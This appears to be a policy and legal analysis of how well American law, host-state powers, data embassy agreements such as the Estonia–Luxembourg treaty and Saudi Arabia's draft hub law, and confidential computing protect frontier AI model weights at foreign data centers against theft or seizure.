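A country can criminalize some acts even when people commit them elsewhere. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main grounds for jurisdiction international law recognizes. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Several states can therefore have a valid claim to regulate the same data center.

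Enforcement abroad is much more limited. A state may not send its police to search or arrest people in another country without that country's consent. An American judge's arrest warrant for a man in Abu Dhabi may be valid under American law, but American officers cannot carry it out there unless the United Arab Emirates agrees. Even in *Verdugo-Urquidez*, where the agents needed no American warrant, they arranged the search with the Mexican police.

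The main American law against stealing trade secrets, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, applies abroad. Section 1832 covers theft for commercial benefit and carries up to 10 years in prison. Section 1831, *Economic espionage*, covers theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and carries up to 15 years. Section 1831 also covers unauthorized copying, downloading and transmitting, so a thief can break it without removing the original. Weights would normally qualify as a trade secret if their secrecy gives them economic value and their owner takes reasonable measures to protect them.

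American courts assume that a criminal law stops at the border unless Congress indicates otherwise. Congress therefore added section 1837, as the Department of Justice's *Extraterritoriality* explains. Under the United States Code's *Applicability to conduct outside the United States*, the Act covers conduct abroad if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or an organization formed under US federal or state law.
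- Someone committed an act in furtherance of the offense in the United States.

An American engineer who copies weights in Abu Dhabi meets the first condition. An Emirati technician doesn't, and neither does an Emirati company that employs him. An American cloud company's local subsidiary probably doesn't either if it was formed under Emirati law. In those cases, prosecutors would need an act in the United States, which could be as minor as an accomplice in California sending the technician a password. But if a local employee copies the weights from a local server and gives them to a local official, there may be no such act.

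Prosecutors could try other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) lists computer fraud, wire fraud and the transport of stolen property among the charges that often accompany trade-secret theft. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the most useful here, because it covers foreign computers that affect American commerce or communications, as a server running an American company's model probably does. It is less useful against insiders, because under *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) someone entitled to open a file does not break this law merely by opening it for a bad purpose. A technician with no right to open the weights would therefore be easier to charge than an administrator with that right.

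Proving that a foreign government was the intended beneficiary can also be difficult. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, the Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint reported that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the year he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He later sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for the remaining counts. Prosecutors had this difficulty even though the crime took place in the United States, the American victim cooperated and the defendant was in custody. If the thief had worked for the host state at a foreign site, much of the evidence of his motive would be in that state's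 files.

### Getting records from another country

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators a customer's emails because they were stored on a server in Ireland. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires email and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, even if the server is abroad. Investigators still need the proper legal order, which for the content of emails or files is usually a warrant from a judge.

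If someone stole weights, the CLOUD Act would help investigators most with the suspect's own accounts. If a technician in the Gulf used Gmail to arrange a sale, or uploaded the weights to an American cloud service, the FBI could get the evidence without the host country's help. The CLOUD Act was not written for ordinary business records such as a site's door logs, camera footage and staff files, but a grand jury can subpoena an American company for records it controls abroad.

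These orders don't let an agent enter the building or take a disk. They also have little force against a local operator that does no business in the United States. If the host country's law forbids the company from sending the records, the company may have to break one country's law to obey the other's. American courts can consider that conflict, but they don't always excuse the company.

Richardson and colleagues point out that Chinese law, like US law, lets the government compel the country's companies to hand over data stored abroad. Beijing can therefore demand that a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data center turn over whatever it has learned there.

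Prosecutors use mutual legal assistance to get evidence that only the host country can reach. The Justice Department sends a formal request to a designated office in the host country, which passes it to local police or a local court. If the two countries have a treaty, the host must help, with exceptions that usually include its security and other essential interests. Without a treaty, an American court can send a letter asking for help, but the host can ignore it. The process often takes months, and a data center may overwrite its camera footage within weeks.

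A request also has to describe the case, which is harmless if the host country is a victim of the same theft. But if the host country's intelligence service recruited the technician, the request gives that service a summary of what the FBI knows.

### Remedies after a theft

The developer can sue without waiting for prosecutors. Since 2016, a federal law has let owners of trade secrets sue in federal court, in some cases over theft abroad. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, after engineers left Motorola's Malaysian office for Hytera and took thousands of documents with them. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that Motorola could recover money under the 2016 law for Hytera's sales around the world, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. The court relied on section 1837, which also extends the criminal law abroad.

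Hytera wanted to sell its product to American customers. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model in secret might never do anything with it in the United States, and foreign governments have broad immunity from American lawsuits. A suit is therefore more useful against a company that builds a business on stolen weights than against a state that uses them for hacking.

The government can also impose sanctions, which require no trial and no help from the host country. On 24 February 2026, it imposed sanctions for the first time under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defense contractor, had stolen eight hacking tools from his employer, according to the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). He pleaded guilty in the United States to stealing such tools and selling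 them to the Russian broker Operation Zero, according to IANS's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker in cyber theft case* (2026). The broker's owner was outside American custody, so the government sanctioned him, his company and an affiliated company in the UAE. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies the Emirati company as Special Technology Services.

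Sanctions of this kind freeze property in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing business with the target. They can seriously hurt a company that needs dollars, foreign banks or American chips, but a technician paid in local currency probably has little property the United States could freeze. Washington would also hesitate to sanction a company such as G42 if American AI companies depended on it. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents sanctions as a response to thieves whom courts can't reach, but one case is too little evidence to show whether they deter anyone.

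The United States needs a thief in custody to put him on trial. It has an extradition treaty with Malaysia but not with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the UAE's constitution forbids extraditing citizens. But many people who work in the UAE are foreigners, whom a government can expel without a treaty. In 2020, Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian fraud suspect, and the UAE handed him over to the FBI. The UAE was free to refuse, and it probably would refuse to hand over someone who had been working for its own intelligence service.

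American officials can also wait for a suspect to travel. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation companies, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. Belgian police arrested him at the FBI's request, and a court in Ohio later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A data center technician who learns of an American indictment can avoid such an arrest by staying in their own country.

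### The same suspicion in Virginia and in a host country

A recent case at OpenAI gives an idea of how quickly American authorities can act at home. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on 30 September staff in San Francisco found a recorder behind a television in a room that executives used. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer with no authority to attend meetings there, near the room on several earlier dates. OpenAI told reporters that it gradually cut off his access while it worked with the FBI (The Western Journal, *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*).

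On 8 October, prosecutors argued that the case should stay secret until Alfozan's arrest because he might flee. The FBI arrested him the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI has found no sign that he took model weights.

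Suppose that alarms go off in separate incidents at two data centers, one in Virginia and one abroad. In each case, a server holding a model's weights has written a terabyte to an unfamiliar drive, and the door log shows one technician in the room. An American company owns the Virginia site and employs the technician. A local company owns the foreign site and rents servers to an American developer. The technician there is a citizen of the host country, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

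In Virginia, the company's security team sees the alarm, the door log and the camera footage within minutes. It can lock the technician out, or leave his access partly open so that he doesn't notice the investigation. At the foreign site, the developer sees the alarm from its American office but has to ask the landlord for the footage and the door log, so the technician's employer learns of the suspicion at once. The developer doesn't have to ask if its contract gives it its own cameras and a direct feed of the door log.

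The Virginia company calls the FBI, and prosecutors can tell the company to preserve evidence, subpoena the technician's bank and phone records, and get a warrant for his email. In the foreign case, the developer also calls the FBI. Agents can examine the developer's logs and, with a warrant, the suspect's accounts with American providers, but they can't get his local bank records without the host government's help. American intelligence agencies may be able to listen to his calls, but a court might not be able to use what they collect.

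Investigators next try to recover the drive. In Virginia, a judge can issue a warrant to search the technician's home and car within hours, and agents may find the drive before he passes it on. Abroad, the FBI officer at the embassy has to ask the host country's police to search. A friendly government that wants to protect its reputation as a safe place for AI might search the same day, perhaps faster than a formal request would allow. A reluctant one can stall by asking for more documents. If the technician works for the host's intelligence service, the drive has probably already reached a government office, and the police may report that they found nothing.

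The FBI can arrest a technician suspected of stealing weights from a Virginia data center before he leaves the country. American officers can't arrest a technician at a foreign site, so he doesn't need to flee. The host country may prosecute him under its own laws, which would be reasonable if the investigation is honest. If it doesn't, an American grand jury can indict him in his absence, provided that prosecutors can show that part of the crime took place in the United States or can use a law that applies abroad, such as the computer fraud statute. He then risks arrest if he visits a country that would extradite him.

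At trial in Virginia, the prosecution has the equipment, the footage and witnesses whom the court can order to appear. In the foreign case, a trial happens only if the suspect travels or the host country hands him over. By then the evidence may be mainly the developer's own logs, and the defense would ask who else had access to a building the developer never controlled.

An arrest in either country may come too late to prevent further copies. A quick search might still recover the drive holding the only stolen copy, but the delay abroad makes this less likely. Anyone planning a foreign site should therefore plan for the possibility that investigators can't recover stolen weights, and put more effort into preventing the copying.

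The developer also needs to find out how the theft happened and whether the thief left anything behind. In Virginia, it can bring in the FBI and outside specialists, sweep the rooms for hidden devices and send suspicious parts to a laboratory. Abroad, it needs the landlord's permission to open shared areas, and its specialists need visas. The host government can also insist that its own investigators keep the parts. A developer that can't inspect the site properly may have to stop running its models there.

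### What an American operator restores

Some of these problems would be smaller if an American company ran the foreign site. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common that is. They searched public sources on 193 countries and listed 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States, through the third quarter of 2024. They looked for the nationality of each project's operator. Because few projects publish their computing capacity, they used announced investment as a rough substitute.

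American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the roughly $360 billion in investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, though the study probably misses many Chinese projects.

The 48 percent could be too low, because Richardson and colleagues found no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. If they leave those out, the American share is:

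48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75 percent

That calculation assumes the missing projects resemble the others, which they may not. Large American cloud companies publicize their investments widely, so researchers are more likely to identify them as operators than they are to identify small local companies. The list also predates the Gulf agreements of May 2025, including Stargate UAE.

The study also defines "operator" broadly, as a company that either runs the building or provides cloud services there. An American cloud company renting a hall from a local landlord could therefore count as the operator even though the landlord controls entry to the building. Equinix, an American colocation company, also counts, although it may control the building but not its tenants' servers. The 48 percent is therefore the share of foreign computing where an American company has at least one of these roles. The share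 where an American company controls both the building and the machines is probably lower.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

54 percent + (46 percent × 48 percent) = 76 percent

They describe this as the share of global capacity over which the United States could claim jurisdiction, and they stress that a claim does not guarantee control. The calculation combines capacity that American police can reach with a warrant and capacity where the US government can only give orders to a company, although the two are very different when it comes to the theft of weights.

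If an American company operates a site abroad, US authorities regain much of the visibility they would otherwise lose. The company can hire and vet the staff, keep the logs in the United States and report a suspicion without first telling a local landlord. US authorities also regain some legal power, because American courts can order the parent company to produce records and punish it for refusing. The company can also remove a suspicious technician from the site immediately, without help from either government.

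An American operator restores much less operational freedom. The company's guards can't search a technician's home, and the FBI still can't arrest him. Working for an American company doesn't make him an American under section 1837. The company's local managers are also subject to the host's law and may be fined or imprisoned if they obey an American order that the host forbids. An American operator helps most when the host also wants to catch the thief, and least when the host itself is behind the theft.

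## What the host state can demand, and how data embassies would limit it

A host state can get a model's weights without stealing them. It can order the company that holds them to hand them over, which is called compelled access, or to change its systems so that officials can get in. Brookings notes that governments may have the legal power to give either order, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests.

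Lawmakers wrote these powers mostly for criminal investigations, to obtain evidence such as emails and bank records. No government has publicly used one to get the weights of a closed frontier model. But the wording is often broad enough to cover any file or machine, and a government could find grounds for a request, such as a crime planned with the model's help.

### Legal routes in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Britain

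The table compares the two Gulf states with Britain, a close American ally.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and seizure in criminal cases | Prosecutors can authorize it under the Criminal Procedure Law (Federal Decree-Law 38 of 2022) | Prosecutors can authorize it under the Law of Criminal Procedure of 2013 | Police usually need a warrant from a magistrate or judge under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 |
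| Security powers | State Security Apparatus law of 2003 | Law on Combating Terrorism Crimes and their Financing of 2017 | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 |
| Emergency powers | Martial law under Article 146 of the constitution | The king's urgent measures under Article 62 of the Basic Law | Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
| Where a company can object | Federal courts, which hear administrative disputes with the federal government | The Board of Grievances, except over acts of sovereignty | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, for orders under the 2016 Act |

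Search and seizure is the simplest way for the host state to get the weights. If a prosecutor in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh thinks a server holds evidence, the police can usually take it without asking a judge.

The security laws are vaguer and reach further. In Saudi terrorism cases, prosecutors and the Presidency of State Security can monitor communications, search property and seize assets without a judge's approval. Both answer directly to the king, and the law defines terrorism broadly. In the UAE, the State Security agency can hold a suspect for up to 106 days without judicial review, and its remit includes activities that harm the economy. A detained local engineer who knows an administrator's password would probably reveal it well before the 106 days ended.

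Special economic zones don't remove these powers. The financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own commercial law and courts, but federal criminal law still applies there. Saudi Arabia has a special zone for cloud computing, whose rules were due to take effect on 16 April 2026. Companies in the zone are exempt from the ordinary laws on company formation, registration and trade names, but Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones* (2026) warns against reading this as a full exemption from Saudi law.

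A government can also make access a condition of doing business. Cloud companies that run data centers in Saudi Arabia have to register with the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which can set terms for them. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it. That access can be through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. Evaluators can do much of this work without taking a copy of the weights, but a state that wanted a copy could write a similar rule requiring one.

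Localization rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country, work less directly. On 6 October 2026, Saudi Arabia's data authority proposed that companies store personal data in the kingdom, though they could still transfer it abroad under the existing rules, according to Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026). Only certain sectors must store data there now, and National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026) finds it unclear how the new requirement would apply to backups and distributed cloud services. Weights are not personal data in the ordinary sense, so a developer could probably keep them in Texas. But if customers' data had to be stored in Saudi Arabia, the developer would have another reason to run the model there.

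In an emergency, the host state's powers are nearly unlimited. The Saudi king can take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom's safety, and British ministers can make regulations that let them requisition or confiscate property. The Emirati constitution and the Saudi Basic Law both provide for compensation when the state takes private property for the public benefit. Compensation helps a company that has lost a building, but it can't restore the secrecy of weights that have been copied.

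### Britain's order to Apple

The best-known recent case of a government demanding technical access comes from Britain, a US ally. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act, a British minister can give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the technical ability to carry out warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal the notice's existence without permission.

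In January 2025, the British government reportedly gave Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted backups of users around the world. Apple could not read these backups, because only the users held the keys. In February it stopped offering this kind of encryption to new British users, and it took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October British newspapers reported that the government had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. Because of the secrecy rule, outsiders mostly learn about such notices from leaks and the tribunal.

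Such a notice could force a company to weaken the system that protects a model's weights, if the company's AI service counts as a communications service, which it may under the Act's broad definition. The notice would not itself give Britain the weights. An equipment interference warrant is a more direct route, because it lets the intelligence services hack or tamper with equipment to obtain information. It also requires a judicial commissioner's approval.

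Apple could ask the minister to review the notice, go to a tribunal and count on pressure from Washington. Getting the first demand dropped still took months, and a second one followed. A company in the Gulf would have fewer ways to challenge a demand. The Saudi Board of Grievances can annul government decisions, but it cannot hear cases about acts of sovereignty, and the government would probably argue that a security order is one. Emirati courts can hear a complaint against a federal agency, but a company would have to sue the government that supplies its permits and perhaps its electricity. Brookings expects host states to gain this kind of leverage as American companies come to depend on sites that are expensive to move. Pressure from Washington may be the only remedy that works in the Gulf, and it requires the company to be able to tell Washington about the order.

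### When American law forbids what local law demands

Suppose the host's security service orders an American cloud company's local subsidiary to hand over a server holding a developer's weights, and to tell nobody. The company may break American law if it obeys.

Advanced AI chips usually go to the Gulf under a BIS license that restricts who may use them. A company that gives the server to a security service is changing the user and probably needs a new license. A willful violation of the export rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Stored Communications Act also generally forbids American cloud companies to give a foreign government the contents of customers' files, except under an agreement like those the United States has with Britain and Australia. Courts have not settled whether the Act protects a developer's weights on a server abroad.

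The weights may have less legal protection than the server that stores them, because BIS has rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the only US export rule written for model weights. If the security service asks for a copy of the weights and leaves the server in place, the company may have a much weaker argument that US law forbids it to comply. Contracts with the developer may forbid sharing the weights, but a host court can disregard them.

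American courts, mainly in antitrust cases, have sometimes excused companies for acts that a foreign government forced on them within its own territory. A company can't rely on that defense in an export case. When the host state forbids a company to send records to an American court, the judge should consider whether the company tried in good faith to comply with the court's order, as the Supreme Court held in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958).

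A local manager will probably obey a host-state official who makes a demand in person, because the host state can arrest the manager immediately. American prosecutors can charge the parent company only later, and only if they find out that the manager complied.

The company has few good options once the order arrives. It can contest the order or ask Washington to intervene, but both take time. It can wipe the server, but destroying what the authorities have demanded may be a crime, and the local staff would be held responsible. The company is better off if nobody in the host country can produce readable weights from the start, though the host can then order changes to the system, as Britain tried to do with Apple.

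### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

A data embassy would take most of these powers away from the host in advance. It is a data center, or part of one, that the host country agrees to treat as subject to another country's law. The best-known example only partly fits that description.

Estonia runs much of its government online. After cyberattacks in 2007 disabled banks, newspapers and government websites, it began looking for a place abroad to keep its most important records. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for a dedicated space in a data center there. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published the text with an explanatory memorandum in *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017).

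Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg may not search, requisition or seize them. No Luxembourg official, police officer or soldier may enter without Estonia's approval. In a fire or other dangerous emergency, officials may assume Estonia's approval.

Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from every form of legal process. Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores on the site as its state archives, which are also inviolable. It also lets Estonia use any encryption it likes in its official communications. Luxembourg has to give the space the same protection as its own facilities.

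Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, called Estonia's site in Luxembourg "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019). The agreement does not go that far. Under Article 8, international and EU law govern it, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps. The site is still Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has given up the right to use many of its powers there. Ukraine is planning a similar data center abroad. A deputy minister said in October that it would have diplomatic status like an embassy's, but that Ukrainian law would not apply there, according to Finance.ua's *Україна планує створити за кордоном дата-центр для державних даних*.

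The agreement also gives no immunity to people. Luxembourg can't search the server room, but it keeps its ordinary powers over the technicians who work there, unless they have diplomatic status for some other reason.

### Are servers covered by the rules for embassies?

Estonia and Luxembourg needed an agreement because they doubted that existing diplomatic law was enough. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes the premises of a diplomatic mission inviolable. But it defines these premises as buildings used for the mission's purposes, such as representing the home state, negotiating and reporting on local conditions. Servers that process tax returns don't obviously serve any of these purposes.

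The best argument that the Convention covers a data center comes from Article 24, which protects a mission's archives "at any time and wherever they may be". Digital files can be archives, but they have to belong to the mission, and a country's land register or health records normally belong to other parts of its government.

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote in the preamble to their agreement that the Convention was "not sufficient" for hosting data. Luxembourg's government stated in the memorandum that the site was not an embassy in either legal or diplomatic terms and that the Convention did not apply to the agreement, although it had inspired many of the provisions.

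Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, is more optimistic about what states can achieve by agreement. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026), she argues that a state can effectively exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory by tailoring international law and combining it with new technology. That is compatible with Luxembourg's position. Two governments can agree to give a server room the protection of an embassy, but a company or government would be unwise to assume that a server room has any such protection without an agreement.

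Few countries have set up data embassies so far. Estonia put one in Luxembourg, and Monaco did the same in 2021. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports that Gartner, a company that advises technology buyers, expects at least 15 percent of nations in unstable regions to have formal data embassy agreements by 2029. That forecast concerns governments' own data.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

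Saudi Arabia wants to offer such sites commercially. On 14 April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which despite its name is mainly about data centers. A hub is a data center in the kingdom, or a physically separate part of one, where foreign law governs some or all of the data. The draft has three versions:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
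| Data | A foreign government's, for its sole use | An operator's own or its subscribers' | The content of a provider's customers |
| Who runs it | The foreign government | An approved operator | An approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Agreement between governments | Required | Required | Not necessarily |
| Governing law | The foreign government's | That of the country that signed the agreement | That of the customer's home country, if the Saudis have approved it |
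| Immunities | Similar to diplomatic ones, on terms set by the agreement | Unclear | None |
| If the Saudis end it | Protection continues for the period in the agreement | Protection continues for the period in the agreement | Protection continues for 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |

The table is based on several law firms' summaries. The entries on law and agreements come mainly from Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), and those on immunities from CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

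Law firms disagree about the extended hub, the type that matters most to an AI company. Clyde & Co describes it as a place where an operator hosts services for itself or its subscribers. Bird & Bird's *KSA* describes it as holding a foreign government's data under an operator's management. CMS thinks the draft suggests immunities for extended hubs but doesn't clearly grant them. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the rules for private hubs also apply to extended ones unless the parties agree otherwise.

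Saudi authorities could still intervene in a private hub during an emergency. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, they could act in a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Many uses of a general-purpose AI model could fit that description. If customers in Saudi Arabia used a hosted model to write propaganda against the government, for example, officials would have grounds to demand access to the servers.

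The law does not seem to be in force, so a developer can't rely on any of these protections today. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* reported in January 2026 that the kingdom had not enacted the draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* gives the same status, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still described it as a draft on 27 August. There has been no public sign of enactment since. If enacted, the law would take effect 60 days after its publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

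Bahrain has had such a law since 2018. It lets foreign customers of Bahraini cloud services keep their data under their home country's law, so it is closer to the virtual hub than to Estonia's agreement.

### G42's Digital Embassies

The Emirates' version comes from the company G42 (2026), which announced its Digital Embassies at Davos on 20 January, together with a system called Greenshield. Governments would first sign agreements with each other that determine whose law applies to the data. Greenshield, which G42's subsidiary Core42 runs, would then apply the agreed rules to the machines by controlling who can log in, how the system handles data and what auditors can check. The aim is to keep a country's data under that country's law when the data moves between data centers.

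G42's announcement is advertising, and it names no government that had signed up. Any protection would depend on agreements between governments, and G42 published none. The announcement also omits the terms that would matter most in a dispute, such as when Emirati police could enter or what would happen if the UAE withdrew.

G42 offers digital embassies to governments that want to run AI on their own data, and its announcement doesn't mention private developers' weights. If an American company put its model in one anyway, an Emirati company would run the access controls. Because G42 has close ties to the Emirati government, the embassy would give little protection against an order from that government. The UAE's separate security assurances to the United States could add some protection.

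*AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), by the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain, tried to standardize such arrangements. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), the framework lists subjects for governments to negotiate: where the data may be, who can access it, who audits the site, how strong the encryption must be and how a tenant can leave. The framework is a voluntary reference and gives nobody immunity.

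### Would a private developer's weights qualify?

An agreement like Estonia's would probably not protect an American developer's weights on the developer's own servers, because it covers only data that the Republic of Estonia stores and equipment that it owns. The US government could lease the space, own the machines and store the weights itself, but it would then be running a commercial service for a private company, and the host might object that this had little to do with government archives.

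A Saudi private hub would have the same problem, because only the foreign government may use it. An extended hub would suit a developer better, if Clyde & Co's reading is correct. The US government would have to sign an agreement with the Saudi government and ensure that the developer complied with American law and international standards. It could insist that the agreement give the weights, servers and staff clear immunity.

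A virtual hub would need less diplomacy. If a developer rented servers from a Saudi-based provider, its weights would probably count as customer content, which includes software and data. American courts would then have exclusive jurisdiction over the weights and, as Bird & Bird points out, could issue binding orders to produce or preserve them. CMS expects the Saudi authorities to help enforce these orders. This would give American investigators some of the legal authority they otherwise lose abroad. But the site's door logs and camera footage belong to the provider, so they would probably not count as customer content. The provider would also be a Saudi company, whose staff Saudi officials could question and arrest.

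If the developer ran the virtual hub through its own Saudi subsidiary, it would be the provider, and its weights might not count as customer content. In that case, the draft would protect customers' chats better than it protects the weights.

### If the host ends the agreement

Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their agreement with 24 months' notice. After it ends, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If Luxembourg can't identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives and may give them only to a legal representative of Estonia. The agreement therefore covers the case Estonia fears most, an invader replacing its government.

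The Saudi draft offers much less protection, because the Council of Ministers could end an arrangement on grounds of national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the other country ceased. But the Vienna Convention requires a host to respect an ordinary embassy's premises and archives even after relations break off or during a war.

The length of the notice matters less for weights than for a government's records, because a developer has other copies. It can delete the foreign one within minutes and lose only the service, so 120 days is plenty. The developer mainly needs the immunity to last until it has wiped or removed the last disk, and it needs the right to wipe the machines without the host's permission. It would be sensible to write both into the agreement, because a host that wanted the weights might cancel the agreement and seal the building on the same day.

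If the host violates the agreement, the remedies are slow. Under the Estonian agreement, each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator. After three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint any remaining arbitrators. The tribunal's decision is final and binding, but by the time it rules, the host could have been running the stolen model for most of a year.

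### Immunity against the host's own spies

Internet Policy Review describes data embassies as a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. That bet is reasonable against lawful demands, because a host that has promised not to search the site can't send in a prosecutor without openly breaking an agreement with another government and losing credibility with other countries that might want to store data there.

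Immunity protects much less against covert access, because spying on embassies is common even though the law forbids it. In 1984, American specialists found bugs in 16 typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs had been transmitting what the staff typed, in some cases for years. The Soviet Union had the typewriters altered before delivery, so it didn't have to search either building. A host could do the same with equipment on its way to a data embassy.

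The right to exclude people makes covert access harder. If host officials, the landlord's technicians and other tenants all need permission to enter, the developer can use its own guards, investigate every unexplained visit, and sweep the rooms for hidden devices without asking the landlord. A local search warrant would be invalid in a data embassy, though an officer posing as a fire inspector might still get in by citing an emergency.

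If the host offered the same status to everyone, a Chinese government data embassy in the same building would also be inviolable, and the host's counterintelligence officers could not search it for equipment aimed at the American servers next door. An American agreement would therefore need to cover the neighboring rooms as well as the developer's own.

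## Keeping weights unreadable to whoever holds the hardware

A developer that can't control a building can still try to make the weights useless to anyone who reaches the servers. Ordinary encryption does part of this by scrambling a file so that it can be read only with a secret key. Developers can encrypt weights in storage (on a disk) and in transit (on a network), so a thief who takes a disk from a data center in the Gulf, or taps the cable leading to it, gets nothing of value without the key.

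A server has to decrypt a large model's weights before it can use them, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a model that size. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a server copies the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic (usually Nvidia GPUs), when the service starts. The weights then stay there, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that on an ordinary server, an administrator or someone with physical access can read them. Disk encryption therefore protects the weights only while the server is switched off, and a server that answers customers runs day and night.

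Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, even from the machine's administrator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists it among the measures for protecting weights. Confidential computing requires both the server's main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, which encrypts part of the ordinary memory, and the accelerator, which blocks outside access to its own memory.

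### Loading a model at a foreign site

Suppose an American developer rents a server in the Gulf with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia accelerators. It encrypts the weights in Texas, sends the encrypted file to the Gulf and keeps the key on a key server in the United States. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed Nvidia's part of the process through experiments on the H100, its first accelerator with this protection. Loading the model goes roughly like this:

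1. The machine starts in a measured state. A program that Nvidia built permanently into the accelerator checks Nvidia's signature on the next program before running it, and the checks continue from program to program. The hardware also records a fingerprint of each program, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The Intel processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server for the developer's software. It encrypts this part's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives.
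3. The chips sign attestation reports. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each accelerator during manufacture. From this, the accelerator derives a signing key, which it uses to sign a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. The Intel processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
4. The key server in the United States checks the reports, which is called remote attestation. It follows a chain of certificates from each chip back to the chip's maker, asks whether the maker has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
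5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can open it. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. It encrypts them again with a temporary key for the trip to the accelerators, which decrypt them inside a protected region of their own memory. A hardware firewall keeps the operator's software out of that region.

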